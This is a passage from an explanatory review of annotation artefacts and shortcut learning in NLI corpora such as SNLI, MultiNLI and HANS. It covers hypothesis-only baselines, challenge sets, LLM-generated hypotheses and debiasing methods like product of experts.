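| ADD-1 | Sentences with an adjective added or removed | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Captions altered by rules | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
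| MPE | Simplified captions | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The model beat the majority class on six of the ten corpora, with its largest gain, nearly 35 points, on SNLI. SICK and MPE also use photo captions, but the model gained nothing on either. Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK, and suggested that SNLI and SICK might differ because of how they were made, since people wrote SNLI's hypotheses freely while the SICK team derived its sentences by rule.

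The table supports that explanation, but not conclusively. All four corpora without a gain have 10,000 pairs or fewer, and all six with a gain have at least 25,000, so the LSTM may have had too few examples to learn from in the small corpora. For MPE, at least, Poliak and colleagues have separate evidence that the clues are weak, because even the words most associated with one label are spread fairly evenly over the labels. In SNLI's development set, 88% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, whereas few of the words they list for MPE reach 70% for any label.

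A gain can also have sources other than the habits of people asked to write hypotheses. SPR asks whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient. Its hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label correctly without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as knowledge of the world, which is legitimate to use but isn't what NLI is meant to test. In FN+ the clue is bad grammar. For example, replacing a word in "That is the way the system works" produced "That is the way the system creations", which is labelled as not entailed. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as not entailed, 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

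Poliak and colleagues argue that inference requires using the premise, and recommend reporting a hypothesis-only score for every new corpus. They also argue that this score should be the baseline when it is well above the majority-class score, and Román Jaimes follows this advice for SNLI. By that standard, a system with 65% accuracy on SNLI has shown almost no ability to make inferences. Other researchers have since found similar clues in MedNLI, where doctors wrote the hypotheses.

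### Easy and hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues next asked how much the clues had inflated the published scores. They called a test pair easy if fastText had predicted its label correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. They then retrained three strong neural networks on the full training data, including the premises, and scored them on each subset. DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network) performed best.

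| DIIN tested on | All pairs | Easy subset | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

The overall score is the average of the two subset scores, weighted by subset size, so we can calculate the size of the easy subset from the table. If e is the easy share of SNLI, then 93.4e + 72.7(1 − e) = 86.5, so e = 13.8 / 20.7, or two thirds, which matches fastText's 67.0%. Most of the pairs behind an SNLI score therefore have labels that a simple word-based classifier can guess from the hypothesis alone.

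The researchers concluded that such systems "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". But DIIN's 72.7% on the hard subset shows that it was doing more than guessing, because a system that always made the same guesses as fastText would score zero there.

The hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to guessing. If a pair's gold label is mistaken or disputable, a classifier that has learned the usual patterns will tend to predict a different one, and the pair will end up in the hard subset. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. On samples of just under 300 pairs from each subset, RoBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer, scored 98.9% on easy pairs and 83.1% on hard ones. GPT-4o, a general language model used without fine-tuning, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. Unless GPT-4o had learned SNLI's clues from copies of the corpus in its training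 data, much of its 11-point gap must have another cause.

### Whether full models guess

The success of a hypothesis-only model proves that the corpus contains clues to the label, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on whole pairs uses them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to a student who learns from examples that make it possible to cheat. If the teacher hides half of each question, the student has to cheat, but a student who sees the whole question may still learn the proper method.

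Tsuchiya had already tried to test whether models trained on both sentences rely on the hypothesis alone. He trained two LSTM systems on complete SNLI pairs, then replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. On the easy pairs, which his hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, the two systems still scored 66.0% and 56.7%, well above the 36.6% from always choosing the most common label. On the other pairs they scored about 34%. He concluded that on easy pairs the systems were predicting labels from the hypothesis rather than performing inference.

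That conclusion is too strong, because a system that falls back on the hypothesis when the premise is unreadable may still use the premise when it can. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to tests that remove part of the input. The model has never been trained on such input, so its answers may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Ignatev and colleagues used a less artificial replacement for the premise, the sentence "Something is happening". RoBERTa then gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy pairs and 28.1% of the hard ones. The clues in the hypothesis clearly affected its answers, but its accuracy on the easy pairs fell by nearly half, so it must normally use the premise a good deal even for those pairs.

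Srikanth and Rudinger designed a better test, which keeps the hypothesis and its clues but changes the premise so that a different label becomes correct. They chose SNLI pairs that a simple model (either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a word-count model given both sentences) had labelled correctly, and edited 300 premises by hand. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is a contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is an entailment.

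A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get every edited pair wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, got about 73% of the edited pairs right, while the word-count model got 16%.

| Label before the edit | Correct label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
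| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

This is good evidence that RoBERTa usually uses the premise, but the "they don't" in the title is too strong. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set, so it did noticeably worse once the clues pointed to the wrong label. Part of the drop may come from debatable labels, since the two researchers' agreement on the edited pairs was a kappa of 0.78. Debatable labels can't easily explain the score of 42% on pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. A neutral hypothesis usually contains an extra detail that the premise doesn't confirm. One likely explanation is that RoBERTa had learned to treat such details as a sign of neutral, and often did so even when the edited premise confirmed them.

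Román Jaimes found a larger effect by focusing on the strongest clues. He took SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained phrases such as "nobody is" and had a language model edit the premises to change the labels. His small transformer labelled both the original and edited pairs correctly only 63.5% of the time.

Elazar and colleagues extended the question to other corpora with a test that needs no hand editing. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same corpus. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the model's label should change to neutral, or to "not entailed" if there are only two labels. The label changed at least 97% of the time for models fine-tuned on the small RTE corpus, but only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, for those fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

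Prompted models can show the same weakness. GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of the MultiNLI pairs with no solved examples in the prompt, but on only 62.0% with nine, even though the examples raised its accuracy on the normal test. It may have picked up the clues from the examples. Elazar and colleagues also consider whether GPT-3 had memorised MultiNLI pairs during its original training.

The MultiNLI figures may overstate how often models ignore the premise. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because the random pairs often weren't neutral. For example, a caption about a man at a chalkboard contradicts a caption about a person hiking if both describe the same photo. In a check of 50 random MultiNLI pairs, people judged every pair unrelated, but a model trained on MultiNLI may not treat them that way. Chen and colleagues found that such a model often treats two unrelated sentences as descriptions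 of the same event and labels them a contradiction. A model that still predicts "contradiction" after the swap may therefore be using the new premise. It is harder to explain why a model would still predict "entailment" unless it ignored the premise.

How much a model relies on the clues thus depends on both the model and the corpus, and a hypothesis-only score is a poor guide to that reliance. Elazar and colleagues found reading comprehension corpora in which a model could do very well without the passage, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the passage changed. Srikanth and Rudinger call hypothesis-only results "agnostic warning signs", and that interpretation has become common. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on a different topic, treats it as settled and describes a successful baseline of this kind as showing that a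 cue exists, "not that models use it".

### What a low score fails to rule out

A corpus can still contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can't beat chance, but a model that sees the premise can read the label from it.

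Testing a premise-only model would expose that trick, so in the other version they made the label depend on both sentences. Every premise gets one of three code words (A, C or E) and every hypothesis gets one of three others (B, D or F). A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral and A with F means contradiction. The meanings rotate for C and E, so every code word occurs equally often with every label. Neither sentence alone predicts the label, but a model can solve the whole corpus by memorising nine combinations.

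They also found a milder version of this problem in the real SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, correcting 15% of its earlier errors. In one of these pairs, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Given the hypothesis alone, BERT predicted entailment. With the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction, although it still had no information about this boy's expression. It apparently relied on the fact that children who look at the camera in SNLI captions are usually smiling.

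Prompting a general model with the hypotheses alone is a much weaker test than training one on the corpus's own hypotheses, because a prompted model has had little chance to learn which words go with which labels in that corpus. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a corpus about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two language models prompted this way scored only 21% to 29% F1, and concludes that the corpus is robust against simple artefacts. But if a model sensibly answered "neutral" whenever it had no premise, its macro F1 on balanced data would be about 17%, however many clues the hypotheses contained.

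### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models are cheaper and faster than crowd workers, so researchers increasingly use them to write training and test data. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the clues in hypotheses that give away the label. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the original SNLI instructions, with a small change to the output format, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. This produced 133,629 training pairs per model. They also tried PaLM 2, but dropped it after agreeing with only 77% of its labels in a sample of 300 pairs. In samples of the same size, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

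They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set and tested them on separate pairs from the same source.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4 followed the instructions most accurately and also produced the most predictable hypotheses. The phrase "swimming in a pool", which like "sleeping" conflicts with nearly any caption, occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that Naive Bayes with only ten words passes 60% on each of the model-written sets but barely beats the majority class on SNLI.

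The models' hypotheses show patterns similar to the workers', but more extreme. The models used general words such as "person" and "outdoors" for entailments, invented feelings and intentions for neutral hypotheses, and sometimes copied words from the instructions, including "couch" and "catch". A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's. The longer study also found similar gender stereotypes in the human-written and model-written hypotheses. In GPT-4's, for example, "woman" was associated with baking and "man" with mowing.

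The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. About 2,500 people worked on SNLI, while each new set came from a single model with a single prompt, so the human data would probably be more varied anyway. The models also handled each premise separately, so they couldn't follow the instruction not to reuse the same sentence for many captions. A prompt that showed a model its earlier answers might have reduced the repetition. But the labels in GPT-4's set were at least as accurate as SNLI's, so checking labels alone would not have revealed the problem.

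## Shortcuts that compare the words of the two sentences

A model can use both sentences and still avoid inference. In the training data, a hypothesis whose words nearly all occur in the premise is usually an entailment, so a model can do well by counting shared words and ignoring word order. A hypothesis-only model can't reveal this shortcut because it isn't given the premise.

Word overlap also helps predict the label in newer corpora. *SEA-NLI* tested a rule that labels the pairs with the most shared words "entailment", the middle group "contradiction" and those with the fewest "neutral". The rule reached an F1 of 57% (averaged over the labels, weighted by how common each label is) before the corpus was filtered. After filtering, it still reached 54% on the normal test set and 40% on the hard one.

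In MultiNLI, word overlap is the strongest clue to entailment when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 such training pairs labelled entailment and only 261 with another label. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep its rule about shared words. That leaves only 128 of the 392,702 training pairs from which it can learn that rearranging the same words can change their meaning.

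### The three heuristics in HANS

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI learn one or more of three heuristics, or rules of thumb. The last column shows how many MultiNLI training pairs fit each heuristic and how many break it.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Fit / break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
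| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set, a set of test pairs built so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. For each of three heuristics, it has five sentence templates in which the heuristic works and five in which it fails. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. One template, "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", produces premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", with the hypothesis "The actor ran".

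The researchers chose words that would make sense in either role, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student." They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counted a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment, because those two are hard to separate here. If the judge helped the actor, for example, the actor may have helped the judge too, although a reader would probably assume not.

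"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested ESIM, BERT, Decomposable Attention and SPINN, all trained on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words across the two sentences and ignores their order, while SPINN combines words phrase by phrase according to the sentence's grammatical structure.

| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, entailed pairs | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
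|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every HANS column. BERT scored about 55% overall, and the split by label shows that it answered "entailment" almost every time. Decomposable Attention doesn't take word order into account, so it could not solve many of the lexical overlap pairs, but ESIM, which processes words in order, did no better.

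BERT's few successes were uneven. It correctly labeled 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second, but none of the pairs that only swap subject and object. Sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entail neither "The doctor resigned" nor "The lawyer danced". BERT rejected the first kind of conclusion about half the time and the second kind almost never.

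HANS is hard for people too. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, even after more than half were excluded for failing simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences are easy to misread, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", in which the senators received the money. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models failed only on the non-entailed pairs.

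A more serious worry is that the HANS sentences are unlike any in MultiNLI, so a model might treat them differently from ordinary text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ordinary pairs instead. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI without seeing the labels, kept those that predicted a label, and then edited each pattern out of pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences. If a classifier became less confident in the associated label, it had been using the pattern. The patterns included word overlap and negation, which the language model had not been told to look for. Of the ten patterns, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa, which did not use the clues to contradiction that BERT relied on.

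### Changing a single word

While HANS tests grammar, *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tests word meaning. Each hypothesis is a premise from the SNLI training set with one word or short phrase replaced. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word occurs in the SNLI training data, and three workers checked each of the 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, so people find the new pairs easier.

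| System | SNLI test | One-word test | One-word test after adding MultiNLI to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| Residual encoder (a stacked LSTM) | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% | not reported |

The three ordinary systems lost between 22 and 33 points. KIM, which adds information from WordNet, a database of relations between words, lost only five. A simple rule that looks up the original and replacement words in WordNet scored 85.8% without any training.

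These scores are worse than they look, because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions and a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, more than any system in the table. The ordinary systems probably leaned towards entailment because the two sentences share nearly every word. That would also explain why ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, since entailment is the correct answer there. Because of the imbalance, the test couldn't expose a system that leaned towards contradiction. Glockner and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to SNLI.

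ESIM seems to have learned conflicting words one pair at a time. Its accuracy was 40% when no training contradiction had the original word in its premise and the replacement in its hypothesis, 71% when one to four did, and 91% when five to nine did. It scored 96% on colours, which are common in captions, but 25% on countries and 3% on planets. It evidently hadn't learned the general fact that a thing can't be in two countries at once.

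### The stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began by examining 100 MultiNLI pairs that the residual encoder, the best single system in the 2017 competition, had got wrong. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation. High overlap led the system to predict entailment even for unrelated sentences, and low overlap led it to predict neutral for real entailments.

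They then built six large tests automatically. The table gives accuracy on the matched genres for the residual encoder and for the competition's best combination of systems. The numerical test has no matched version because its sentences come from algebra problems.

| Test | How they made the pairs | Residual encoder | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | No change | 74.2% | 73.7% |
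| Antonyms | Pair a sentence with a copy in which one word becomes its opposite | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number, or add "more than" or "less than" | 21.2% | 30.3% |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2% | 63.7% |
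| Spelling | Misspell one word of the hypothesis | 51.1% | 68.3% |

All six systems in the study did worse on every test than on the original pairs. The antonym results fit the pattern in HANS. The sentences in each antonym pair differ by only one word and are supposed to contradict each other, but on average 86% of the systems' errors on these pairs were predictions of entailment.

Despite its name, the word overlap test lowers the overlap, because "true" rarely occurs in the premise. This led the systems to answer "neutral" too often. For the best combination, false neutrals rose from 33% of errors on the original pairs to 85% on this test. Naik and colleagues had expected the "not" in the negation test to produce false contradictions, but there too the increase was in false neutrals, which suggests that the extra words hurt accuracy more than the negation did.

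People who labelled a sample of the pairs with "and true is true" at the end of a sentence agreed with the original label 91% of the time, so the ending, though unnatural, barely affects a reader who understands the rest.

### Missing examples or missing ability

A model may fail a challenge set because it cannot do the task, or only because its training data never required it to do so. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to distinguish these causes in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a trained model on a few examples from the challenge set, then retested it on both that set and the original test set.

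If the model now does well on both the original and challenge sets, researchers conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the original score falls, the two sets conflict, perhaps because the challenge set has artefacts of its own.

They found all three outcomes among the stress tests. ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation, with no real loss on MultiNLI. Further training barely helped on spelling and length mismatch, though ESIM's gap on length mismatch was already only 2.5 points.

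On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap, but its MultiNLI score dropped substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentences, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't have to. Three rules label 82% of the 7,596 pairs correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
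3. If only the premise does, answer "entailment".

The challenge set had a shortcut too, so a good score on it would have shown little about arithmetic.

Even when retraining closes the gap, the model may only have learned to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple LSTM on pairs ending in "and false is not true", which raised its score on the negation test from 51% to 69%. When they changed the ending to "green is not red", the retrained model scored 49%. Closing the gap is therefore good evidence that the training data lacked something, but weak evidence that the model has acquired a general skill.

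McCoy and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment on HANS, adding 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set. BERT and ESIM then got nearly every HANS pair right. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, because it can't represent word order however much data it is trained on.

To check whether the models had just memorised the templates, the researchers tested them on templates left out of training. BERT got 100% of the subject and object swaps right without having trained on any. But when its training data contained only passives that entail their hypotheses, it scored 0% on passives that don't, and vice versa, apparently because it had learned to give every passive the same label.

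The added pairs also helped on a test made by other researchers, in which the hypothesis swaps the two sides of a comparison. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

For BERT, then, missing examples are the better explanation. Other research had already shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. But few examples in MultiNLI trained it to use that ability when choosing a label.

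### The same model trained a hundred times

If few training examples contradict the overlap shortcut, whether a model adopts it may depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training pairs and the random starting values of the final layer, which picks the label.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
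|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MultiNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the pairs on average, but on HANS, some runs rejected most of the swapped sentences and others rejected none. The earlier score of 0% on swaps was therefore partly due to chance, and a comparison of two models based on one run each may measure only chance differences between runs. This variation matters because researchers still use HANS to judge training methods. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), for example, reports gains for fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models, mostly on the non-entailed pairs. The general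 finding still holds, since even the best BERT run did little better than chance on non-entailed pairs with lexical overlap.

The runs may have found two different solutions rather than better and worse versions of one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. If training is like walking downhill towards fewer errors, they found that the runs that relied on overlap ended up in a different valley from those that used grammar.

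### Replacing words while keeping the reasoning

Most of these tests change the amount of overlap, the grammar or the correct label, so a drop in accuracy can have several causes. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) is designed to keep all three fixed. It replaces a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences of an existing pair with the same new word. For example, if a yellow dog is running in a field, then a yellow dog is running outdoors, and the inference still holds when "teenage" replaces "yellow" in both sentences.

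The new words come from language models trained to fill in blanks. Each must be the same part of speech as the original, more probable in that position, and absent from the rest of the pair. The researchers rated 91 of 100 sampled SNLI variants as good. The method occasionally makes a label wrong, as when it produced "The short player is tall".

Fine-tuned models score almost as well on the variants as on the original pairs when each variant is counted separately. BERT scored 89.6% on the original SNLI pairs chosen for the test and 88.9% on their variants. MERGE also scores the variants in groups of 20, and counts an original pair as solved only if the model labels enough of its variants correctly. When models had to label at least 90% of the variants correctly, scores fell by between 4 and 9 points. BERT lost 4.9 points and OPT-1.3b, a small text-generating model fine-tuned on SNLI, lost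 8.6. In a later round that included MultiNLI, the scores of two prompted language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, fell especially steeply as the required percentage rose.

Zgreabăn and colleagues instead emphasise that most models match their original accuracy only if the requirement is lowered to about half of the variants. But this would happen even if inconsistency were rare. Suppose a model gets every variant right for 85% of the pairs and every variant wrong for 6%, with the remaining 9% spread evenly in between. Its average accuracy is 89.5%, and the share of pairs with at least half their variants right is also 89.5%. The two figures would still match if only 1% of the pairs had mixed results. The loss at the 90% requirement is a better measure of the problem, and it is far smaller than the losses on HANS or the one-word test.

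That is partly because MERGE leaves the shortcuts in place. The two sentences in each variant share as many words as those in the original pair, and a hypothesis-only model still scores 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI ones. A model that only counted shared words would give the same answer to every variant of a pair. MERGE can therefore show that a model is sensitive to irrelevant changes of wording, but not that a consistent model is reasoning.

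## Ways of removing shortcuts from the data or the model

The simplest way to remove clues from a corpus is to delete the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right. Gururangan and colleagues considered this but saw two problems. First, deletion can create new clues. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 83% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions. If those contradictions were deleted, "no" would occur only in entailments and neutral pairs, so a model could learn that it rules out contradiction. Second, deletion removes inferences worth learning. The word "animal" is a clue to many entailments in SNLI, but a model can also learn from those pairs that dogs are animals.

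To measure how much deletion helps, Liu and colleagues listed phrases that occur mostly with one label, removed the SNLI training pairs that contain them, and retrained several models. The table shows the results for ESIM. Here a test pair is easy if its listed phrases all suggest the right label, and hard if they all suggest a wrong one.

| Training pairs | Share of SNLI kept | Full test | Easy | Hard |
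|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| Without phrases tied to one label over 80% of the time | 67.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| Random sample of that size | 67.4% | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| Without phrases tied to one label over 50% of the time | 4.0% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Random sample of that size | 4.0% | 76.8% | 94.6% | 48.9% |

Removing the strongest phrases raised accuracy on hard pairs by 2.7 points but lowered it on the full test by 1.4. Accuracy on easy and hard pairs still differed by 21 points. Stricter deletion left only about 22,000 pairs for training and narrowed the gap further, but mainly because accuracy on the easy pairs fell sharply.

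Gururangan and colleagues thought it would be better to balance the clues across the labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this without deleting anything. They estimated the probability of each pair's label given only the hypothesis, then weighted the pair by one divided by that probability. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are entailments and 10 are neutral. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the others gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Every label then has a total weight of 100, so the presence of "no" doesn't help the model predict the label.

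The weights removed most of the clues. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the score of a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI fell from 0.85 to 0.53. For DIIN, which was trained on whole pairs, weighting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 73.8% to 75.4% but lowered it on the full test from 87.0% to 78.9%. With MultiNLI, accuracy fell even on the hard pairs, from 66.2% to 62.2%. One likely reason is that a few unusual pairs get very large weights, so the model in effect learns from a smaller corpus. The clearest benefit was on JOCI, a corpus in which MultiNLI's clues point to the wrong labels, where the accuracy of DIIN trained on MultiNLI rose from 41.2% to 48.6%.

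### Training against a biased model

Other researchers left the data alone and changed how the model learns from it. Two groups applied a method called product of experts to NLI at about the same time: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. It works as follows:

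1. Train a biased model that sees only the clues, such as the hypothesis alone or the number of words the two sentences share.
2. For each training pair, multiply the probability that the biased model gives each label by the probability that the main model gives it.
3. Divide the three products by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Compare this combined prediction with the gold label, and adjust only the main model to reduce the error.
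5. After training, discard the biased model and test the main model alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The biased model strongly favours contradiction, while the main model, which also takes the premise as input, weakly favours entailment.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Main model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
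| Product divided by the sum (0.24) | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.667 |

Training raises the right label's score in proportion to how far its predicted probability falls short of 1. If the gold label is contradiction, the main model alone gives it 0.2, so ordinary training would make a correction of 0.8. The combined prediction gives it 0.667, which reduces the correction to 0.333. If the man is napping and the gold label is entailment, the correction grows from 0.5 to 0.792. The main model therefore learns much more from pairs where the clue misleads than from pairs where it works. It learns nothing from a pair if the biased model is certain and right, and it trains as usual if the biased model gives every label one third.

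The table shows accuracy before and after this change in training. InferSent is an LSTM-based model that turns each sentence into a single vector, and the co-attention model closely resembles ESIM.

| Study | Main model | Clues given to the biased model | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | Hypothesis | SNLI: 90.5% → 90.1% | SNLI hard: 80.5% → 82.2% |
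| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | InferSent | Hypothesis | SNLI: 84.2% → 80.4% | SNLI hard: 68.9% → 73.7% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | Overlap and grammar | MultiNLI: 84.5% → 84.2% | HANS: 61.9% → 66.3% |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | Overlap | MultiNLI: 84.2% → 83.0% | HANS: 62.4% → 67.9% |
| Clark and colleagues | Co-attention | Overlap | MultiNLI: 78.7% → 76.6% | HANS: 50.6% → 53.7% |

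Every model scored higher on HANS, the harder test, but lower on the ordinary test, where the clues still help, though BERT's drop was small. The improved HANS scores are still modest, since guessing would score 50%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a blunter method, which multiplies each pair's error by (1 − b)², where b is the probability that the biased model gives the gold label. A pair with b = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.04, and a pair with b = 0.1 gets 0.81. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 69.3%. InferSent scored 73.5% on the full SNLI test and 73.1% on the hard subset, so the advantage of easy pairs had almost disappeared. The gap closed mostly because InferSent got worse on the easy pairs. It gained only four points on the hard pairs, and since about two thirds of the test pairs are easy, its accuracy on those must have fallen from roughly 92% to 74%.

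A main model can also learn to offset the errors of the biased model it is trained with. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial clue to MultiNLI hypotheses, along with a marker that showed when the clue was worthless. The biased model saw only the clue. When the marker showed that the clue was worthless, the main model learned to give the label it suggested a probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%. This offset the biased model's error during training, but in testing the main model is used alone, with no such error to offset. The researchers fixed this artificial case by having the main model set the biased model's weight for each sentence pair, but on HANS that version raised BERT's score by less than two points.

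A bigger limitation is that someone has to identify the shortcut in advance. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only biased model, BERT's HANS score didn't improve (60.4%, against 61.9% with ordinary training). With one biased model for each kind of clue, BERT improved on both HANS and the hard MultiNLI pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes the need to identify the shortcuts. It trains a weak model on whole pairs in the normal way, assuming that the model will learn shortcuts, and then uses it as the biased model.

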